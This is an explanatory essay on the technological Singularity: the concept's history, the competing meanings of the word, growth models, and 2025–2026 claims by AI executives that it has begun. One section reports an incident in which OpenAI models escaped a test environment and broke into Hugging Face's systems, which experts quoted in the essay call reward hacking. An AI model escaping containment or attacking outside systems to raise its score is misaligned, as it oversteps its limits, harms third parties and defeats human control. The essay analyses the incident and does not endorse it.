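# The technological Singularity and the claim that AI progress is now in its run-up

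## What the Singularity and the time before it are supposed to be

The technological Singularity is a supposed point or period in which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The idea goes back to a conversation between mathematicians in the 1950s. A science-fiction writer gave it its present name in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's books popularized it. Since 2025, several leaders of AI companies have applied the idea to the present. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote much the same that month (Fortune, 2026).

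Critics who reject that claim disagree about what "Singularity" means. Riemer and Peter, in an article that the University of Sydney (2026) also published, hold that the term "has a precise meaning", which is that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, setting off an acceleration that humans can no longer predict or control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, remarked that nobody even knows what the word means. Marcus is closer to the truth but overstates it, because the word has several fairly clear meanings. Writers switch between them, often within a page.

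### Where the word comes from

Mathematicians were the first to use the word "singularity". *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), explains it with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Astrophysicists then adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where density appears to become infinite. Around a black hole is the event horizon, a surface beyond which an outside observer sees nothing. The word therefore carries two ideas, a quantity that grows to infinity and a boundary that blocks the view, which need not go together when people apply it to technology.

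The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in Ulam's 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

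I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that it would design still better machines and start an "intelligence explosion", though he did not call this a singularity.

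Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, joined the two ideas. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, by his own account, which is quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he said that a science fiction writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to hold technology back.

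Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, set the idea out at length. The cause of the coming change would be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he saw four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
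- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only one of the four routes is AI in the ordinary sense, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was probably the easier one. The 2026 declarations are only about AI.

Vinge expected a break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them. Humans can simulate "what if" scenarios in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations even faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he thought concerned ordinary progress. Vinge's Singularity required superhuman minds, and without them, he wrote, we would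 get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues that computing power and other information technologies already grow exponentially, and that people will merge with their machines as this growth speeds up. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls human-level AI "just the precursor". He expects the Singularity itself in 2045, when machines will redesign themselves too quickly for people without enhanced brains to follow. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date seems to rest largely on extrapolating hardware trends.

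### The terms that go with it

People often treat several related terms as synonyms for the Singularity. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Within superintelligence, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The distinction matters for prediction because we can at least guess what a very fast human would do.

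*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build better ones. It makes a large difference how much of the work humans still do and which part AI takes over. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three loops: AI improving AI software, AI improving chip technology, and AI improving chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, whereas the production loop requires building factories. A company could automate the software loop completely while people still ran the other two.

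*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence or to transformed economic growth. It may be slow or fast. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) adds that it may be local, meaning confined to one system or small group, or may involve the whole economy. Speed is separate from self-improvement, since an AI could improve itself slowly for years, and a human researcher's idea could cause a sudden jump.

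*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Unlike AGI and superintelligence, it is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. AI could transform the economy while remaining worse than people at many things, and an AGI might change very little for a time if it were too expensive to run or if its owners kept it in a laboratory.

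### Four meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, sorted views of the Singularity into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The accelerating change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, claims that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong form holds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that can be used to date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's event horizon school claims that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than gadgets could. Its strong form holds that nobody can say anything about that future, because predicting what smarter minds will do would require being as smart as they are, just as predicting a chess computer's moves would require playing as well as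 it does. The intelligence explosion school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, claims that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong form holds that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

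The three core claims support one another, but the strong ones mostly conflict, as Yudkowsky points out. For example, extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong horizon claim because it forecasts what superhuman minds will bring about. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress should stop following the old curve once such AI arrives. Someone who combines Kurzweil's dates, Vinge's unpredictability and Good's runaway growth in intelligence therefore holds an inconsistent position.

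The strong horizon seems the weakest of these. We can be sure that a good chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move, so ignorance of the steps leaves room for some knowledge of the outcome. Kurzweil similarly replies that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without having been inside one. Vinge explained the name by saying, "Things are completely unknowable beyond that point," in a remark that Elon University reprints. But he did not keep to one sense either. In his 1993 essay he calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and some pages later he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". Riemer and Peter's precise meaning is therefore less precise than they suggest, because it combines superhuman minds, the runaway and the failure of prediction, which may or may not arrive together, into one definition.

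Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in the literature and noted that some critics wanted to drop the term. Most of the nine fall under Yudkowsky's three headings. One of the others is nearly the opposite. It holds that technology follows an S-shaped curve and that the Singularity is the inflexion point, where change is fastest, after which progress slows. D. J. LePoire fitted such curves to the history of physics and got a midpoint of 1925, which would put the Singularity in that field about a century ago.

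Sandberg also treats the mathematical sense, in which a growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The arithmetic is short and worth having, because much of the later argument about data turns on it. Let X be the stock of knowledge or technology, g a constant, and φ (phi) a number for how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. Then

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = g\,X^{\varphi}$$

If φ equals 1, the result is *exponential growth*, which has a constant doubling time. If X starts at 1 and g is 0.1 per year, X doubles about every 6.9 years but is finite on every date. If φ is less than 1, X still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is greater than 1, the result is *hyperbolic growth*, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. With φ at 2 and the same starting values, X equals 1/(1 − 0.1t) after t years. The first doubling takes five years and each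 later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

A shrinking doubling time does not by itself show that a curve will reach infinity in finite time. In one of Sandberg's examples, X grows at the rate (1 + log X)·X. The solution is exp(eᵗ − 1), whose doubling time shrinks forever but which never reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm in that formula changes the solution to exp(tan t), which reaches infinity when t is about 1.57. Faster doublings are therefore evidence of acceleration, but predicting a date for the Singularity requires knowing much more about the shape of the curve.

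Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Kurzweil says growth rates will stay finite but will be so high that growth looks vertical to us. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) grants that a rapid rise in machine intelligence might not be a singularity in the strict sense, but he keeps the name because the resemblance is close enough. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which physicists take as a sign that the theory no longer applies. In the same way, an infinity in a growth model suggests that some factor missing from the model will take over before growth gets that far. The model may still fit well until then, so the infinity is a poor reason to dismiss it.

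SF Encyclopedia mentions the suggestion that the Singularity has already happened, because our networked, phone-carrying existence is beyond anything earlier versions of our culture could have predicted. This is at least defensible if the Singularity is a horizon of prediction and the people predicting lived in 1900. It is false in the mathematical sense, since no growth curve has reached infinity. Good's sense concerns whether machines are designing better machines, so the strangeness of mobile phones to a Victorian is irrelevant to it.

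### What the pre-Singularity framing asserts

Calling the present the run-up to a Singularity defines it by an event that has not happened, whereas historians can call the late 1930s "pre-war" because they know that war followed. People who call the present a run-up are claiming that a Singularity is coming, that it will come soon, and that present events are signs of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, since good evidence for one may not support the other two.

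The term "pre-Singularity" has no settled definition. Alberta West News (2026), a blog with little authority, wrote in January that "we remain firmly in the pre-singularity era", and meant only that no general-purpose AI existed yet. That is closer to denying the run-up claim than supporting it. The writer Mark Pesce (2026) prefers "peri-singular", for a time in the midst of the change. He describes this time as a gradient "between not-so-much and utterly overwhelmed", and recalls that Vinge called him a "Gradualist" for expecting a long run-up.

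The framing is much older than these labels. The conversation in Ulam's obituary already described history as "approaching" its singularity. In 1993 Vinge wrote that humanity was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that we were in the early stages of the transition, and in *Reinventing humanity* (2006) that we were "on the threshold". In August 2026 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) used the word threshold again, for machines that begin to accelerate their own evolution. This history shows that people can feel strongly that they are at the edge while still decades away from it. It doesn't show that the latest speakers are wrong, since a correct warning may follow several premature ones.

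What "before" means also changes with the sense of the word.

| Sense | What the Singularity is | What "shortly before it" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | A period of growth too steep for unenhanced people to follow | We are on a lower stretch of the same curve |
| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | The arrival of greater-than-human intelligence | No such mind exists, and one soon will |
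| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Machines design better machines in a runaway | People still do a necessary part of the design work, and soon will not |
| Mathematical singularity | A growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date | Today lies close to the date that a fitted curve gives |

Fast progress so far does not show that a Singularity is coming. Sandberg's overview includes the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which growth starts out exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling. Early on, it is very hard to tell from an exponential curve. When a quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth from its starting value. The claim that a Singularity is coming therefore needs some reason to think that the ceiling is far away, or that each generation of machines will improve the next by enough to keep the process going. Vinge was confident,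 but still allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all".

In 2005, Kurzweil based his claim that the Singularity was near on the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, before it turns explosive. A pure exponential has no such stage, because the apparent knee depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year chart seems to show it taking off in the last two or three years. On a twenty-year chart, those first ten years look flat, including the apparent take-off, and a new knee appears near the right-hand edge. In the other three senses, the Singularity would have a real date, but the recent past may not reveal whether it is near. Vinge thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it. "Shortly" also needs a number. Kurzweil's early stages were to last forty years, and a government or firm would plan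 very differently for forty years than for two.

The remaining claim concerns signposts, events or measurements that are said to show that the Singularity is near. An event counts as evidence to the extent that it is likelier if the Singularity is near than if it is not. The rule for changing one's mind is

$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid E)}{P(\text{not near}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{not near})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{near})}{P(E\mid \text{not near})}$$

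where E is the event and P stands for probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a near Singularity a 10% chance, and then sees an event that had a 90% chance of happening if it is near and a 60% chance if it is not. The odds go from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 6, so the 10% becomes about 14%. For the same event to bring this person to even odds, its chance in the "not near" case would have had to be 10%.

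People tend to leave out the second factor. Musk's July 2026 post replied to one about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One might expect such a break-in shortly before a runaway, but also in a world where AI systems have become skilled at hacking while people are still indispensable to building the next system. How much the break-in should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was in that second world.

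## What AI leaders have meant by saying the Singularity is near or has begun

Musk's post was one of a series of declarations that began with an essay by Altman in June 2025. The people who made them run AI companies or laboratories. They see new models months before the public does and know how much of their own research AI now carries out, but they also raise money on expectations about AI, so they gain when others believe them. Their declarations are therefore most useful when they include some of that inside knowledge, and readers still have to work out which sense of "Singularity" the speaker means.

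### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that people debated this hotly on social media. The rest of Altman's essay is much calmer. He thought that digital superintelligence was close, but that life so far was less weird than one would expect, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

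Altman attributes the calm to expectations rising as fast as AI's abilities. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, but soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. As he puts it, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. At about the same time, he predicted that AGI would arrive within five years and have surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*.

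To support his claim, Altman reported that scientists said AI had made them two or three times more productive, and he argued that faster AI research would matter most. He said AI tools were already helping people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded in the same sentence that it differed from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. He also described loops outside the laboratory, such as robots that build more robots and run chip factories. These passages are nearly all conditional. For example, he wrote that progress would be quite different if AI could do a decade of research in a year. The essay's evidence about the present is a productivity gain that unnamed scientists estimated for themselves.

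Marcus called the essay self-contradictory and said it never defines its main term. Both criticisms seem fair. Vinge used the event horizon as an image for a limit on prediction, yet Altman went on to forecast AI that finds novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. "The takeoff has started" suggests a turning point, but near the end of the essay he describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve has no takeoff point, just as Kurzweil's had no knee. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warned in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* against treating the steep view ahead as evidence of a critical moment. Most of the essay makes sense if Altman meant Kurzweil's accelerating change and used "event horizon" and "takeoff" loosely.

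Altman describes OpenAI in the essay as a "superintelligence research company", so he needs the public to believe that superintelligence is coming and not to be frightened of it. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter fasterplease, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and described the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, on the blog thezvi, objected that he was reassuring people about a future that would, by default, go badly.

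### The foothills

On 19 May 2026, after more than two hours of product announcements, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, asked him about the remark a few hours later. Hassabis said that he had chosen the wording deliberately, after some debate, and that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in".

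Later that week, in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he defined the Singularity slightly differently, as the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. That definition puts us a few years short of the Singularity, while his earlier one puts us already inside it. The Stanford definition better fits the image of foothills and his full sentence from the conference as he recalled it, that people looking back in ten years would realize where they had been standing.

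Neither definition requires runaway progress or an unpredictable future. Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, so his Singularity is close to what others call transformative AI. His evidence was also modest. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, had become useful that year, and AI had begun to speed up coding and parts of science and mathematics. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he called this "soft self-improvement", because coding agents were making engineers more productive but systems were not yet improving on their own.

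Hassabis was open about choosing the word to get governments and economists to prepare, and told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" for that reason. At Stanford he said that some of his peers were far too certain in their pronouncements, and that some of the messaging might have ulterior motives such as raising money. A listener could suspect the same of his own line, which closed a product show, although he did attach a date to it. Marcus, who dismissed the later declarations, called "foothills" the safer claim.

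### Musk's repeated declarations

Musk has announced the Singularity more often than any of the others. Marcus traces Musk's statements back to 2017. Windows Central reported that in July 2025, at the launch of Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, Musk said we were at the beginning of an "intelligence Big Bang". In January 2026 he told a podcast that the world had entered the Singularity, which he compared to an event horizon because there was no way back from it. He said AI would surpass human intelligence and bring extraordinary abundance. LaPresse (2026) reported the interview when xAI closed a $20 billion funding round.

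At the end of that month he reacted to Moltbook, a social network where AI bots post messages to one another. He wrote that we were in "just the very early stages of the singularity" and that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power, according to Fortune (2026). On 22 July he posted, "We are in the Singularity". Live Science gives his grounds as AI hacking outside systems and solving open problems in mathematics. About a week later he added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios. That is true, but chess programs and pocket calculators have been superhuman at something for decades, whereas Vinge and Good had in mind machines that surpass people in all areas.

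Electrek (2026), which covers Musk's companies and is harsh on him, lists his earlier forecasts. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when 2025 passed without it he moved the date to 2026. Electrek also connects his AI claims with falling sales and earnings at Tesla. The commercial motive is hard to prove, but the repetition alone makes his claims less informative, because someone who makes the same announcement in January and July would probably have made it regardless of what the laboratories produced in between.

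### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman's podcast remark came out on 25 July 2026, three days after Musk's post. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman said that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch without taking it very seriously, and that they were now living in it. He expected it to be "hugely positive" and called the visions some unnamed rivals had described "quite terrifying". He was describing his feelings about the moment, and he cited no figure or result from inside OpenAI to support them. Reporters had to infer what he meant. ABC News took him to say that AI could now improve itself, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took him to mean AI that surpasses humans.

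Business Insider asked several researchers about the claim, and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* collects their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the Singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, Altman's schedule puts it at least a year and a half away. Altman could answer that he meant the gradual process described in his 2025 essay, which can be under way long before AI does most of the research. That would make his remark consistent with his schedule, but much less newsworthy.

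Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Windows Central reports that he puts the probability of AI ending humanity at 99.999999%. Someone with that view would have every reason to welcome a declaration that the critical moment had come, so his rejection of this one carries some weight.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that a crossing might go unnoticed. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole. A traveller who passes the event horizon can never return, though "everything still seems the same as before". If the comparison holds, the ordinariness of daily life is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. But a traveller who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where the horizon lies and tell when they had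 crossed it, whereas nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

Bostrom based his judgement on what current systems can do. He found only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because these systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) says no for the same reason, that AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. This objection is specific, and a laboratory could remove it by building a system that learns in use.

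Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the speakers had defined what they meant. That is true of Altman, but Hassabis had offered two definitions in one week and Musk had offered one in January. Marcus then considered several possible meanings and found that none applied, because people can still switch AI off, they have not merged with it, and the future has not become wholly opaque. Of ten expert-level tasks he had listed for a bet about AGI, he thought current AI could do two at most, though he has a stake in the bet and made the count himself. He also pointed to companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were quietly rehiring. This is evidence against claims of an economic transformation, but it is less relevant to an intelligence explosion, which could begin in a few laboratories while ordinary employers were still short of staff.

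Other company leaders described similar progress without calling it the Singularity. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up", according to The Week. These positions are compatible because human-level AI need not set off runaway progress. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", Axios reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but said of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". Anthropic competes with OpenAI for much the same investors and customers, so the difference between "in the singularity" and "not there yet" may reflect a choice of words more than a disagreement about what AI was doing in July 2026.

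### Why people read the Hugging Face break-in as a sign

Of the people who answered Business Insider, only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

The incident understandably struck people this way, because many definitions of the Singularity mention a loss of human control, and OpenAI's models had attacked another company on their own initiative to do better on a test. OpenAI described it as the first attack of its kind. Altman's remark came out days after that disclosure, so the two stories became linked, but in the published quotations he does not cite the break-in as proof of anything.

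Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence classed the behaviour as reward hacking, Shivam reports, which means finding an unintended way to earn the score by which people judge a system. The models kept trying to maximize their score, so they gave no sign of setting their own goals. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group made a similar argument to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He said that escape from the test environment would be one part of a singularity, but that the AI would also need its own goals and the ability to sustain itself, and that OpenAI could still shut the models down.

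Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the people involved, telling Live Science that the test environment was badly isolated and that engineers prevent this sort of escape all the time. He and his colleagues had built a system for Britain's National Health Service that keeps work on confidential data behind double firewalls. He thought the declarations were nonsense "to keep the hype afloat". Marcus added that a human had launched the exercise, and that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have stopped it if they had been in place.

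Crowcroft explains how the models got out, but not how capable they were once outside. According to Shivam, Hugging Face's investigation counted about 17,600 actions over several days, which suggests considerable persistence even if the containment was weak. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is more fundamental because it concerns the models' goals. It does little to show that such systems are safe, since a system pursuing a goal that people gave it can still do serious harm if it uses means that nobody approved. But Barrat needed the break-in to show more than danger. An intelligence explosion depends on models designing successors or making themselves more intelligent, and no model did either during the break-in.

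### "Welcome to the Singularity"

On 22 November 2026 Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). He was replying to a post about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced the proof two days earlier, having worked it out with the company's AI model Claude. El Cronista (2026) points out that Musk neither named the model he had in mind nor gave evidence. He was praising a competitor's work, which makes the post less self-serving than some of his earlier ones. But he had already said in January that people had entered the Singularity, so it is odd that he welcomed them to it in November.

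Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied sarcastically, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that we have superintelligence but no car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions (level 5 autonomy), while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does without prior training. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has 17 years of experience of the world, and that self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers.

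LeCun's examples do not strictly refute Musk, because superintelligence concerns *intellectual* fields and driving a car is arguably not one. They are a stronger objection to an argument that Musk left out but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the same day. Wang reasoned that proving the Riemann hypothesis was the highest intellectual achievement, so a machine that could do it had enough raw intelligence for almost any other field and lacked only specialized knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for machines and people. LeCun's example of the teenage driver illustrates that this is often untrue, so a mathematical proof may be little evidence that a machine could, for example, run a company or a hospital.

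Wang's statement also differs from Musk's on timing. Wang expected models to automate AI research soon, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, so by his account the runaway had not yet begun. He was speaking for Meta, whose own models trailed those of its rivals, according to the headline.

The declarations differ a good deal in how far anyone could show them to be wrong:

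| Speaker | Date | Sense of the word | Can anyone check the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2025 | Smooth acceleration, with "larval" self-improvement | Only the forecasts for particular years |
| Musk | January 2026 | A point of no return | No, because he gave no test for irreversibility |
| Hassabis | 19 May 2026 | The era around the arrival of AGI | Roughly, by whether AGI arrives in about 2030 |
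| Musk | 22 July 2026 | Unstated | No; his later gloss, "superhuman at many things", was true long ago |
| Altman | 25 July 2026 | Unstated | Only if he meant self-improving AI, and then his 2028 target counts against him |
| Musk | 22 November 2026 | The arrival of superintelligence | Yes, by comparing AI with the best people in many fields |

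## Theoretical arguments for and against runaway self-improvement

The AI leaders' declarations do not settle whether AI systems that help build their successors would set off runaway self-improvement. Philosophers and economists have debated this for decades, at first without any such systems to study. Much of the dispute is over how much AI research speeds up when the AI doing it improves, which economists have recently begun to estimate.

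### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, and so would set off an intelligence explosion. He expected such machines to design all later ones and declined to guess "what principles they will devise".

I. J. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion has two gaps. First, a machine that outdoes every individual may still be less capable than the thousands of people who built it. This gap closes if people can run many copies of the machine. The second gap is harder to close, because each machine could be only very slightly better than the last, and each improvement could take longer to find than the one before. The machines would then improve forever without an explosion.

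In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that readers could see where it might fail. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
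3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion allows for a far slower process than any that Musk or Altman describes.

Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers's article defines a defeater as something that stops an intelligent system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a ban or a decision not to build a successor. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, that is not a defeater, and the argument fails. An essay about a talk by Chalmers, published on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, took the phrase more broadly to mean absent anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument trivially true.

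Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. The second premise requires that people can easily improve the method that produces AI. Copying brains might not meet this requirement, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He thinks machine learning does meet it, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the second premise looks more plausible now than when he wrote.

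The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers supposes that the first machine more intelligent than its designers builds a successor that exceeds it by the same proportion, and that each later machine does the same. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. This assumes what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if returns diminish. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving but never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

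Chalmers defends the thesis only briefly. He expects a 10% gain in ability to produce breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. As an example, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This shows that a small difference in ability can decide whether somebody makes a discovery, but not that the next discovery comes as easily to someone slightly better than Turing, which the thesis requires. When Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this point.

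As a fallback, he argues that machines only a little more intelligent than people would produce some of the same effects if they ran much faster. Suppose these machines need two years of their own time to design a new generation of chips, and each generation makes them run twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. The weakness of this "speed explosion" is that the chips also have to be manufactured, and a factory doesn't run twice as fast because the machines designing the chips think twice as fast.

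### The growth equation

The effect of diminishing returns is easier to see in the growth equation that Sandberg uses for the mathematical Singularity. With A for the level of AI software, k for a constant and p for how strongly the present level of A feeds its own growth, it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{p}$$

Economists usually measure A by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 from 2019, when OpenAI released the model, to 2026.

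Growth is exponential if p equals 1, slower if p is lower, and hyperbolic if p is higher. If every generation takes equally long, Chalmers's proportionality thesis by itself gives only exponential growth. A runaway in the mathematical sense also requires the generations to get shorter or the proportional gains to get larger.

Let A start at 1 and k be 1 per year. The solution is (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, eᵗ for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5, which gives these values:

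| Years | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After six months, the three curves are so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By the time anyone could tell them apart from the level of A alone, the fastest would be close to the point where it becomes infinite. Economists therefore try to estimate p from how research produces new software, instead of waiting for growth to visibly accelerate.

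### Whether ideas get harder to find too fast

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the hypothesis, including Chalmers, rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers discover the easy improvements early and each later one takes more work.

There is plenty of evidence for this outside AI. As Cunningham and colleagues recount, research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors has found that steady progress requires ever more research effort. The economist Charles Jones built the effect into a standard model in 1995, which in their notation is

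$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort at one time speeds up discovery, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, better software gets more research effort from the same chips. If doubling A doubles L, we can replace L with A, and the equation becomes the earlier one with p = 1 + λ − β. So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

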